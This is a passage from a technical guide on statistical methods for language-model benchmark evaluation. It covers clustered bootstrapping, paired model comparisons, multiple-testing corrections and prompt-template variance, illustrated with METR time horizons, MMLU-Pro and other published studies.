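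The choice depends on the target population. The subjects are strata if the claim is about new passages on these five subjects in equal proportions, and clusters if the five stand in for many others in a claim about reading in general. For most suites, strata is the more accurate description, because the builders picked the subjects by hand rather than drawing them from an identifiable larger set. The interval then applies only to those subjects, so the evaluator can't present it as the uncertainty of a general reading score. The same choice arises with MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two large multiple-choice exams divided into academic subjects.

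The same choice arises with SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 repositories. An analyst who wants to know how a system would do on new tasks from those repositories can resample tasks within each one. An analyst making a claim about software in general needs to treat the repositories as clusters and resample them whole, which leaves 12 observations, one per repository.

MGSM's languages are strata. Every problem appears in all ten languages, so resampling problems automatically keeps the mix of languages constant.

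### When clusters differ in size

When clusters differ in size, the analyst must also choose how to average the scores. An item-weighted mean counts every question equally, so a passage with 16 questions has four times the weight of a passage with four questions. A cluster-weighted mean first averages the scores within each passage, then counts every passage equally.

Imagine that half the 100 passages are short, with four questions each, and half are long, with 16 each. The suite still has 1,000 questions. If model A gets 80% right on short passages and 60% on long ones, its item-weighted score is 64% and its cluster-weighted score is 70%. Both are correct averages of the same answers. The item-weighted score estimates how often A answers a question correctly when questions arise in these proportions, and the cluster-weighted score estimates how well A does on a typical passage.

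Precision is rarely a good reason to prefer one mean over the other. If A were equally accurate on long and short passages, scored 70% overall and had an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the standard error would be 2.7 points for the item-weighted mean and 2.6 for the cluster-weighted mean. Both are larger than the 2.42 points for the suite with equal-sized clusters. An evaluator should choose the mean that matches the claim before seeing the scores, because a 6-point difference between the means could tempt them to pick the more favorable one.

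Either way, the cluster bootstrap redraws the same passages, and only the stored statistic changes. For the item-weighted mean, the analyst must divide by the number of questions in each resample, which may not be 1,000. For example, a resample with 60 long passages has 1,120 questions. Dividing its correct answers by 1,000 would make chance differences in the number of questions look like differences in ability.

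### Benchmarks that report their resampling unit

Two recent benchmarks show what the choice looks like with real data and with statistics more complicated than an average.

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, tested 20 models on requests whose instruction, source text and required answer could each be in English, Spanish or Chinese, giving 27 combinations. They wrote 90 base items and produced each in all 27 combinations, for 2,430 questions per model. Their bootstrap resamples base items, keeping all 27 versions of each item and all 20 models' answers together. They resample whole items because resampling single rows would understate the uncertainty.

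Their main statistic is a range. For each role, they average the success rate by language and subtract the lowest of the three averages from the highest. The range is 11.3 percentage points for the language of the answer, with an interval of 8.3 to 15.6. It is 2.9 points for the source text (1.2 to 4.9) and 1.8 for the instruction (0.6 to 3.3). The bootstrap is useful here because no simple formula gives the standard error of a range.

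The intervals support the paper's conclusion that the language of the answer matters most. They don't show that the language of the instruction matters at all, even though the interval of 0.6 to 3.3 excludes zero. A range can't be negative, and chance alone makes it positive, so an interval for a range will almost always exclude zero. Zhan and colleagues also fitted a regression with standard errors clustered by base item, which avoids this problem. Compared with English instructions, Spanish ones raised success by 1.1 points (−0.5 to 2.6) and Chinese ones lowered it by 0.7 (−2.6 to 1.2), but both intervals include zero. The penalties for the language of the answer were about 11 points, with both intervals far from zero.

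*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) directly compares two resampling units using Lit2Test, a test of how well models propose research. Lit2Test has 200 contexts, each a group of four related papers, and no paper appears in more than one context. For each context, four models each wrote one proposal, giving six pairs. Another language model judged all 1,200 pairs twice, once in each order of presentation.

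An analyst could therefore treat the sample as 2,400 judgements, 1,200 pairs or 200 contexts. The paper rules out single judgements because treating a pair's two orders as independent would double the apparent sample. Its headline intervals come from resampling pairs. But every pair in a context uses the same four papers, and each model's single proposal appears in three comparisons, so one bad proposal can lose three times. Under the procedure above, the context is therefore the unit to resample. When the researchers resampled contexts instead of pairs, the intervals widened by 11 to 27%.

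The four models ranked in the same order in all 10,000 resamples under both methods, which is unsurprising because the gaps between them were large. The researchers scored each model with the Bradley–Terry method, which estimates strength from wins and losses. The top two models scored 1.26 (1.14 to 1.40) and 0.74 (0.62 to 0.87), and their intervals would not overlap even if both were 27% wider. The same widening could easily matter on a leaderboard with closer scores.

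Elsewhere in the same paper, clustering made almost no difference to the interval. A more structured judging procedure agreed with the original verdict in 152 of 180 judgements (90 pairs, each judged in two orders). The interval is 78.9% to 89.4% when clustered by pair and 79.1% to 89.7% with the naive formula. Agreement in one order apparently did little to predict agreement in the other. The researchers were still right to cluster, since they couldn't have known this in advance.

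### METR's time horizon

The 50% time horizon, which the AI evaluation nonprofit METR reports, needs a bootstrap more than any of these statistics. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

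METR's latest results use harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models on abilities that could speed up AI research (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the newly added tasks as far longer than those in the original suite, and some as more open-ended. The interval widths for Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR introduced in January 2026, therefore don't apply to the November results.

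That suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families. A family contains between one and 20 similar tasks, and each model attempts each task several times, typically six to eight. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to each model's results:

probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. METR picks the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

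Each task gets a weight of 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks has a total weight of 4, compared with 16 under item weighting and 1 under cluster weighting. METR reports that dropping these weights changes the horizon by less than 10%.

The bootstrap then works as follows, separately for each model:

1. Draw families at random, with replacement.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks with replacement.
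3. Within each drawn task, draw attempts with replacement.
4. Recompute the weights, refit the curve and store h.
5. Repeat many times and use the spread of the stored values as the interval.

The family is the right choice for the top level. METR also leaves out a whole family at a time when it checks how well different curves predict unseen data, because once a curve is fitted to one task in a family, the others are effectively no longer unseen. The draws at the two lower levels are more questionable because they count some noise twice, as redrawing questions within passages would. This probably makes the intervals a little too wide, although METR has not published a comparison with redrawing families alone.

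They are wide in any case. The first five rows below come from the January release, in which METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which METR researcher Cotra (2026) wrote in March.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
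| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

(Between the two publications METR corrected a fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.)

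The upper limit for Opus 4.6 is so high because the model succeeds at most of the suite, which leaves only the few longest tasks to determine where its success rate falls below one half. When a resample leaves out some of the families that Opus 4.6 fails, the fitted curve crosses 50% at a much longer task length. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so an upper limit of 66 hours depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

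Adding long tasks narrows the interval. The January release increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But a few tasks can still change the estimate a lot. METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 from almost 12 hours to a little over seven, mainly because of its high scores on a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Seven hours is well inside the interval, which is some evidence that resampling families realistically reflects how much the estimate depends on the selection of tasks.

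METR describes the intervals as showing how likely it would be to get the same estimate from an entirely new set of tasks. These intervals are far too wide for questions about the existing tasks. When METR moved to new software for running its evaluations, it compared the old and new software on the same tasks. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software (interval 4.2 to 18.1) and 6.0 minutes with the new (2.8 to 12.4). The intervals overlapped heavily, but a test on the task-by-task differences found that GPT-4o scored significantly higher with the old software. The horizon intervals mostly reflected the selection of tasks, which had not changed.

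### What METR's intervals leave out

A bootstrap refits the same kind of curve to every resample, so it can't detect that the curve is wrong. Under METR's curve, success on very short tasks should be almost certain, but AI models occasionally fail them, and fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower. When METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only improved the model's record. Across the alternative curves that METR considered reasonable, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 35%, though they generally stayed within the published intervals.

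Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian fitted a relationship that was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, and resampling task families could not have revealed this difference.

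The human times are also uncertain. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. For the others, it relies on estimates. People had timed only five of the 31 longest tasks. By METR's analysis, 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four.

The bootstrap intervals partly reflect errors in the task times, although METR lists these errors as a source of uncertainty that its model leaves out. A task keeps its wrong time in every resample that includes it, so errors that vary between families add to the spread of the bootstrap results. Resampling can't correct the bias that the errors cause. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. To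 gauge the bias, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to times with no noise. This suggested that the true horizon of Opus 4.6 might be 25 to 40% lower with the current type of curve. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%.

An error that affects all the task times together is more serious. If the people METR hires are generally slower than the experts it has in mind, every family has the same error, and so does every resample, so the spread between resamples does not reflect it. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated the effects of both kinds of error. Including the uncertainty in individual task times widened the intervals by only 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people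 would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. The growth trend was much more robust, because multiplying all horizons by the same factor does not change the doubling time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

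## Testing the difference between two models

METR compared the results from its old and new software task by task and so found a difference that was not apparent from the two overlapping intervals. The same approach suits models A and B, which answered the same 1,000 questions. The analyst subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question and analyzes only the differences.

### Resampling the differences

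A paired difference is model A's score minus model B's score on the same item. With right-or-wrong scores, it is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 if the models do equally well. For the passage suite, the test takes these steps:

1. Match the two models' rows by item, and keep the items that both models answered. If a model made several attempts at an item, average them.
2. Draw 100 passages with replacement, keeping both models' scores on every question of each drawn passage.
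3. Compute the mean paired difference in the resample, D*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, and get the standard error and interval from the D* values as before.
5. For a p-value, subtract the original gap, D, from every D*. The p-value is the share of the results that are at least as far from zero as D.

Step 1 can change which questions the result applies to. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) put 3,000 questions to four commercial models and dropped every question on which any model returned an error, which left only 1,350. If errors are more common on long or difficult questions, the remaining questions no longer represent the whole set.

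*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) uses this procedure to test whether small changes to French questions affect a model's performance. Each pair consists of one model's results on the original and edited versions of a question. In a reading test, the bootstrap redraws passages. In another test, some items share a word and others share a source sentence, so the researchers put all items connected by such links into one cluster. This works well for overlapping groupings unless the links join most of the suite into a single cluster.

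For a plain difference in averages, a formula again gives the same standard error without simulation. Miller applies the clustered formula to the paired differences instead of the scores. If the passages are equal in size, the standard error is the standard deviation of A's leads on the 100 passages, divided by √100.

### What cancels in a paired difference

In the mixed model for the passage suite, subtracting B's score from A's removes the passage's general difficulty, u, but leaves w, the extent to which the passage favours A:

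difference = β₁ + w + (A's error − B's error).

Anything else that makes a question equally hard for both models, such as ambiguous wording, cancels too. But if A is unusually good at passages about law, its lead will be larger than average on all ten questions about a legal passage, and the differences on those questions will be correlated.

The test therefore depends on the intraclass correlation of the differences, which can be much smaller than that of the scores. Suppose that in the passage suite it is 0.05 for the differences and 0.2 for each model's scores. Then passages that are hard for A are usually hard for B too, and the passage effects on the two models have a correlation of about 0.88.

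Even with a correlation of 0.05, A's true lead would vary a lot from passage to passage, with an average of 3 points and a standard deviation of about 10. If the leads were roughly normally distributed, B would be the better model on nearly four passages in ten.

(Difficulty doesn't cancel perfectly with right-or-wrong scores. If both models get almost everything right on an easy passage, A can't lead by much there. In the earlier example in which A doubled the odds of a correct answer everywhere, its lead was 4.7 points on easy passages and 16.7 on hard ones.)

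Pairing doesn't cancel the luck in the answers, because the two models' random choices of words are unrelated. Miller shows that pairing reduces the variance only by the part due to the models' expected scores on each question. Averaging over repeated attempts estimates those expected scores more precisely, so it works well with pairing. On HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison of two typical models needs a gap of about 11 points to reach p < 0.05. Either pairing or averaging over many attempts reduces this to about 8 points, and using both reduces it to roughly 2 to 4.

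### The 3-point gap

A paired test requires knowing how often the models disagreed, not just their overall scores of 70% and 67%. Suppose both were right on 58% of the questions, both were wrong on 21%, A alone was right on 12%, and B alone was right on 9%.

If A and B had answered separate sets of questions, the variance of the gap would be the sum of the two models' variances:

√((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33)/1,000) = 2.08 points.

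The paired calculation uses the variance of the differences. The models disagreed on 21% of the questions, so the average squared difference is 0.21. Subtracting the square of the mean difference gives

√((0.21 − 0.03²)/1,000) = 1.45 points.

This still treats the questions as independent. With ten questions per passage and an intraclass correlation of 0.05 for the differences, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, and the standard error rises to 1.45 × √1.45 = 1.74 points. The design effect and the original standard error are both 1.45 by coincidence. The z-score is the gap divided by its standard error, and a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

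| Method | Standard error | z | p-value | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, questions independent | 2.08 points | 1.44 | 0.15 | −1.1 to 7.1 points |
| Paired, questions independent | 1.45 points | 2.07 | 0.04 | 0.2 to 5.8 points |
| Unpaired, clustered by passage | 3.47 points | 0.86 | 0.39 | −3.8 to 9.8 points |
| Paired, clustered by passage | 1.74 points | 1.72 | 0.09 | −0.4 to 6.4 points |

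The last row gives the correct analysis for a claim about new passages. An evaluator who paired the scores but ignored the grouping by passage would have reported that A was significantly better. The correct analysis doesn't support that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the models are equally good either, because a lead of 6 points is as compatible with the data as no lead.

Even a small intraclass correlation, anything above about 0.013, would push z below 1.96 and change this conclusion. With 100 passages, the estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.015 even when the true value is zero, so an analyst couldn't reliably tell whether the correlation is large enough to change the conclusion. It is therefore safer to cluster by passage regardless of the estimate.

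Medical researchers have a similar test for right-or-wrong data. McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the items on which two sets of answers disagree. Here it gives (120 − 90)/√(120 + 90) = 2.07, the same as the unclustered paired test. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, which compares patients' answers with their relatives' answers to the same questions, uses a clustered version by Durkalski and colleagues because each pair of people answered several questions. Its statistic is

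(Σd)²/Σd²,

where d is the difference in one cluster, divided by the number of questions in that cluster. For the passage suite, its square root is 1.71. It is slightly below 1.72 because the formula measures the spread of the passage differences around zero, the value under the null hypothesis, and not around their mean. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* uses another clustered version of McNemar's test, by Obuchowski, and groups the readings by the pair of people who made them.

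### Comparing two separate intervals

With clustering by passage, the 95% interval is 65.2% to 74.8% for model A and 62.1% to 71.9% for model B. These intervals overlap heavily, but the data may still show which model is better, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists overlooking this among common misreadings.

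In the passage suite, A would have to lead by 9.6 points for the intervals to stop overlapping, but by only 3.4 for a significant result in the paired clustered test. The gap is partly because checking for overlap adds the two margins of error, which is too strict even for independent scores. Most of it comes from losing the pairing. If an analyst bootstraps each model separately, a resample for A may contain many easy passages while the corresponding resample for B contains many hard ones. The difference between their scores then includes variation in difficulty that cannot affect the real comparison, since both models were tested on the same passages.

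The remedy, which takes no extra work, is to draw one set of passages, score both models on it, and store the difference before drawing the next set. METR bootstraps each model's time horizon separately, but notes that errors for comparisons between models are a bit smaller because the models' results are correlated (METR, 2026).

A single error bar per model cannot serve every comparison on a leaderboard, however it is calculated. Wang points out that two similar models may differ from each other with very little noise while both differ noisily from a third. Kotawala's data on MMLU-Pro give an extreme example. The third- and fourth-ranked models both have standard errors of about 0.42 points, treating questions as independent, and the fifth- and sixth-ranked models have about 0.44. But the standard error of the gap is 0.06 points between the third and fourth models and 0.46 between the fifth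 and sixth, because the third and fourth get almost exactly the same questions right and wrong.

Wang found across many model pairs that the paired error of a gap is roughly the same as the error of one model's score, and offers this as a rule of thumb for when the paired data aren't available. The rule works for the passage suite if the questions are treated as independent, since both errors are then 1.45 points. But Wang did not consider clustering, and with clustering by passage the paired error is 1.74 points while the error of one model's score is 2.42. The rule can't replace the scores on each question, which leaderboards should publish.

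### Unresolved rankings on MMLU-Pro

Kotawala studied the ten highest-scoring models on MMLU-Pro in an archived version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose weights anyone can download. All ten answered the same 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Four of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking were "unresolved" when Kotawala treated the questions as independent, compared with six when the subjects were treated as clusters.

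Kotawala calls a gap "resolved" if the benchmark is large enough for a 5% test to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, and "unresolved" otherwise. A resolved gap has a z-score of at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, where 1.96 is the threshold for significance and 0.84 is the extra margin that gives the test an 80% chance of exceeding it. A gap with a z-score of 2.5 is therefore statistically significant but unresolved.

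The following z-scores come from Kotawala's counts of disagreements and estimated design effects:

| Ranks compared | Gap, points | Design effect | z, questions independent | z, subjects as clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 1.4 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 31.5 | 14.8 | 2.6 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
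| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | 11.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 7 and 8 | 0.91 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.96 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.22 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Clustering moves two gaps below 2.80, which raises the number of unresolved gaps from four to six. One of them, between ranks 5 and 6, also stops being significant at the 5% level. The other, between ranks 4 and 5, falls from a very large z-score to 2.6, which is unresolved but still has a p-value of about 0.01. At the 5% level, clustering raises the number of non-significant gaps only from three to four, although the gap between ranks 8 and 9 is almost exactly at the threshold.

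The fall from 14.8 to 2.6 also shows that even a small intraclass correlation can matter when clusters are large. For ranks 4 and 5, the correlation of the differences is only 0.036, but the average subject has about 859 questions, so the design effect is over 30. Kotawala attributes the correlation to a gap between the two models that comes mainly from particular subjects.

For a single pair, calling the gap "unresolved" adds no information to the z-score, but the term is more useful for planning. In the passage suite, the gap is unresolved at the paired clustered z-score of 1.72, and would have been even at the unclustered 2.07. An evaluator who wanted 80% power to detect a true 3-point gap would need about 264 passages. In 40 comparisons on four other benchmarks, Kotawala found that the paired formula typically required fewer than half as many questions as the unpaired one.

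### Clusters made from the answers

Kotawala checked how far the result depended on the definition of a cluster.

| Definition of a cluster | Unresolved pairs, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| 14 random groups of questions | 4 |
| 28 half-subjects | 5 |
| 14 subjects | 6 |
| 4 groups by difficulty | 9 |

The random groups are a check on the method, and they give the same result as independent questions, as they should. Without them, Kotawala reports that five to nine pairs are unresolved, depending on how the groups are defined. But some definitions are more plausible than others, and both ends of the range come from groups that nobody could have sampled.

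Kotawala formed the difficulty groups by sorting the questions by the ten models' average accuracy and cutting the list into quarters. These quarters were not sampled from a larger set of quarters. Any new version of MMLU-Pro would also have exactly one hardest quarter and one easiest quarter, so a bootstrap that draws the hardest quarter twice and omits the easiest simulates something that can't happen.

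Sorting questions into clusters by outcome also creates correlation, even when the questions are independent. For example, the passage suite could be split into the 120 questions that only A got right, the 90 that only B got right, and the other 790. The difference between A's and B's scores would then be the same for every question in a cluster, so the intraclass correlation would be 1 however the questions were written. Sorting by average accuracy is a milder version of the same mistake. When almost every model gets a question right, the difference between any two models is usually zero, so the easiest quarter contains mostly zeros and the middle quarters contain more disagreements.

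The half-subjects have the opposite problem. Kotawala split each subject into odd- and even-numbered questions. But if one model is better at law, it will tend to lead in both halves of the law questions. Treating the halves as independent clusters ignores that shared lead and underestimates the error.

The number of unresolved pairs is close to four if the subjects are strata, and six if they are clusters. Kotawala tested the second figure by redrawing the 14 subjects 1,000 times, and got five or six unresolved pairs in all but one resample. This stability supports the estimate, but it can't show that the builders chose the subjects at random.

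### A stable error and an unstable correlation

Changing the resampling unit can leave the error of the gap between two models' scores almost unchanged while greatly changing the correlation between those scores. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, found an example in an earlier version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average on six benchmarks. One was MMLU, which has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. Yang and Chen compared redrawing individual MMLU questions with redrawing whole subjects, always giving every model the same draw.

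The standard error of the top-ranked model's lead over its comparator rose only from 0.402 to 0.414 points, and the z-score fell from 2.61 to 2.53. But the correlation between the two models' scores rose from 0.57 to 0.76. If the two models had similar standard errors, each model's standard error must have grown by nearly 40%. Almost all of that extra variation was shared by both models, so it cancelled when one score was subtracted from the other.

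The change was larger in a separate experiment, in which Yang and Chen scored five fine-tuned variants of one small model by averaging their results on MMLU and GSM8K, a mathematics test. The median correlation between the variants' scores was 0.46 when Yang and Chen redrew individual questions and 0.92 when they redrew MMLU subjects. GSM8K has only 1,319 questions but counts for half of the score, so it supplied about 91% of the variance when they redrew individual questions. The variants often disagreed on GSM8K but rarely on MMLU, so the correlation rose when redrawing subjects raised MMLU's share of the variance to about 87%.

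So a correlation between two models' scores has no single value that an analyst can look up and reuse. In the passage suite, it is 0.52 if questions are redrawn and 0.75 if passages are. Miller gives a formula for recovering the paired error from published results:

error of the gap = √(a² + b² − 2 × a × b × correlation),

where a and b are the two models' standard errors. All three inputs must use the same resampling unit. With the clustered errors of 2.42 and 2.49 points and the question-level correlation of 0.52, the formula gives 2.42 points. With the passage-level correlation, it gives the correct 1.74.

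Yang and Chen care about this correlation because a developer may privately test many variants and submit only the best. Luck inflates the best score more when the variants' scores are less correlated. In one of their calculations, 27 variants need the same correction as about 19 independent ones if their scores have a correlation of 0.42, but the same correction as only about five if the correlation is 0.86. Using the wrong resampling unit could therefore make a correction for hidden testing much too strict or too lenient.

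### Comparing many models

Ten models make 45 pairs, and at the 5% level some will probably look significantly different by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 questions. Testing all six pairs without a correction produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulated studies.

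The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so with 15 pairs and a level of 0.05, a difference is significant only if its p-value is below 0.0033. Holm's method applies that threshold to the smallest p-value, 0.05/14 to the next smallest and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. It gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni and never finds fewer differences. On 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions answered by six small models, Mandujano Reyes found five significant differences among 15 pairs without a correction and three with either method. Those tests treated the questions as independent, so accounting for clustering by subject could reduce the number further.

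Chandrahas builds Holm's method into the evalci library and applies it to every pair, including pairs an evaluator might prefer not to report. Holm's method limits the chance of making even one false finding. The library also offers the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is less strict because it limits only the expected share of false findings among the significant results.

None of these corrections replaces clustering, because they all assume correct p-values. They also can't remove a gap that a biased grader produced. For the passage suite, no correction is necessary if the evaluator decided to compare A with B before seeing any scores. If the evaluator chose A and B because they scored highest of ten models, the evaluator has implicitly made many more comparisons, and a z-score of 1.72 is even weaker evidence that A is better.

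## Prompts and models shared across items

The standard errors so far for the passage suite measure how much the score would vary with new passages and the same prompt template. The evaluators could have worded that template in many other ways. If a claim covers other wordings too, its standard error has to include the variation between templates, which resampling passages can't estimate.

### One prompt, one cluster

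Suppose a template raises or lowers a model's expected score by v, and v has a standard deviation of 2 points across the templates that the evaluators might reasonably have used. For one model, the scores then follow

score = β₀ + v + u + error,

where β₀ is the model's average accuracy over all templates and passages, and u is the effect of the passage. The passage suite has 100 different values of u but only one value of v, which affects every row.

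Any two answers in this table share v, even if they come from different passages, so no division of the rows gives independent groups. For a claim about prompts in general, the whole table is one cluster. A cluster bootstrap would draw that cluster every time and get the same score, so its variance estimate would be zero. This agrees with the earlier result that the bootstrap variance averages (G − 1)/G times the true variance, since G is 1 here.

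Resampling passages is more misleading, because it produces a plausible interval. If the template lowers the model's score by 3 points, every resample includes the same loss, so the spread of the resampled scores does not reflect it.

The evaluator can restore independence by treating the prompt as fixed. The analysis then estimates β₀ + v, the model's accuracy with this template. Since v is now a constant, it no longer correlates scores across passages, and model A's clustered standard error of 2.42 points is correct. The claim is narrower, however, because the interval no longer applies to people who word their requests differently.

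### Adding prompts and adding passages

If evaluators put G passages of equal size through each of P prompts, the variance of a model's average score is

σ²(passage)/G + σ²(prompt)/P + σ²(rest)/(G × P).

The first variance is between passages, the second is the variance of v, and the third covers all variation specific to one combination of passage and prompt, including randomness in the answers. For a suite of unrelated questions, the number of items replaces G.

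With one prompt, the first and third terms together make up the 2.42² that the analyst gets from resampling passages. Adding the prompt term gives a standard error of √(2.42² + 2²) = 3.14 points. With five prompts it falls to √(2.42² + 2²/5) = 2.58 points. (The second figure may be slightly too high, because any part of the 2.42 that belongs to the third term would also shrink.)

Adding passages cannot bring the one-prompt error below 2 points, and it lowers the coverage of the ordinary interval. The next table shows the coverage of a 95% interval from resampling passages when the claim is about all templates, assuming that effects are normally distributed and only one template is used.

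| Passages | Error from passages | True error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.42 points | 3.14 points | 87% |
| 400 | 1.21 points | 2.34 points | 69% |
| 1,600 | 0.61 points | 2.09 points | 43% |
| 10,000 | 0.24 points | 2.01 points | 19% |

The interval narrows around the accuracy for this one template, which is usually a point or two away from the average over templates. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of model answers. The usual interval's coverage fell as the number of items grew, because the variance from the choice of prompt and grader did not shrink.

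A harmful prompt effect can be hard to spot in the raw data. At 70% accuracy, a single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of 0.21. The prompt effect's variance is 0.02², or 0.0004, which is only about 0.2% of that, so the intraclass correlation is about 0.002. Because the cluster holds 1,000 answers, even this small correlation gives a design effect of about 3.

### Prompts and the gap between two models

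A template that lowers both models' scores by 3 points leaves the gap between them unchanged, just as a hard passage does. Templates affect the gap only through the model-by-prompt interaction, which is the difference between A's lead under one template and its average lead across templates. If A's lead varies across templates with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the gap with one prompt rises from 1.74 to √(1.74² + 1.5²) = 2.30 points. The z-score for the 3-point gap falls from 1.72 to 1.31, and the 95% interval widens to −1.5 to 7.5 points. Using five prompts would reduce the standard error to 1.86 points.

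This cancellation requires both models to use the same template. If two developers each publish a score from their own template, the gap between the scores includes both prompt effects. With independent templates, the standard error would be √(1.74² + 2² + 2²) = 3.32 points even if both models were tested on the same passages.

The formulas also hold only if nobody chose the template for its results. If the standard deviation across templates is 2 points, a developer who tries five and reports the best score gains about 2.3 points on average over a typical template. An interval around that score is centred too high, so reporting the average of the five is better than widening the interval.

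### How much do prompts matter?

The figures of 2 and 1.5 points are illustrative, and recent measurements vary widely. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) compared scores on original benchmark questions with averages over many rewordings. For seven small open models on eight tasks, the original wording gave a systematically different score in 38 of the 56 comparisons, and the largest differences were about 15 points. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were less sensitive to wording, but the original wording still shifted GPT-4.1 mini's score by up to 8 points on a movie recommendation task.

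The direction of the shift varied between models. On a rhyming task, the original wording made one Llama model look worse than its average over rewordings, and a Qwen model and a Gemma model look better. This is a model-by-prompt interaction, so pairing the scores would not remove it.

Jo and Wilson also prove that nobody can correct the problem using the original questions alone. In their theory, a score is the sum of the model's true accuracy on a question, the effect of the wording, and noise. Adding any constant to the accuracy and subtracting it from the wording effect gives the same scores, so the scores aren't enough to separate the two if the benchmark's wordings all have something in common.

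These are worst cases on older models. Messing found a much smaller effect on MMLU, where accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt variants. Four draws from a normal distribution span about two standard deviations on average, so this 1.4-point range suggests a standard deviation across prompts of roughly 0.7 points, some of which is random variation in the answers. Messing attributes 2.7% of the variance to prompts.

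That small share would still matter on the complete benchmark. With 14,042 questions, treating questions as independent gives a standard error of about 0.3 points, less than half the error a single randomly chosen prompt would contribute. The prompt becomes the main source of error because the benchmark has so many questions.

*Brittlebench* (2026) and the study behind the 2.7% measure different things, so their results don't conflict, even though Messing reports that *Brittlebench* attributes nearly half of performance variance to rewordings that preserve the meaning. *Brittlebench* nests the rewordings in items, so its prompt component describes how much a model's result on one question changes when that question is reworded. That component is also an upper bound, because the researchers ran each version only once and couldn't separate the effect of the wording from chance.

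Variation of this kind mostly averages out over a suite. If half of the 0.21 variance came from wordings specific to each question, it would contribute about 1 point to the standard error with 1,000 independent questions, and the ordinary item bootstrap would already include it. A template effect shared by every question would contribute 2 points even if it made up only 0.2% of the variance, and the item bootstrap would miss it completely. So when a study reports the share of variance due to prompts, readers need to know whether the items shared those prompts.

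### Giving each passage its own prompt

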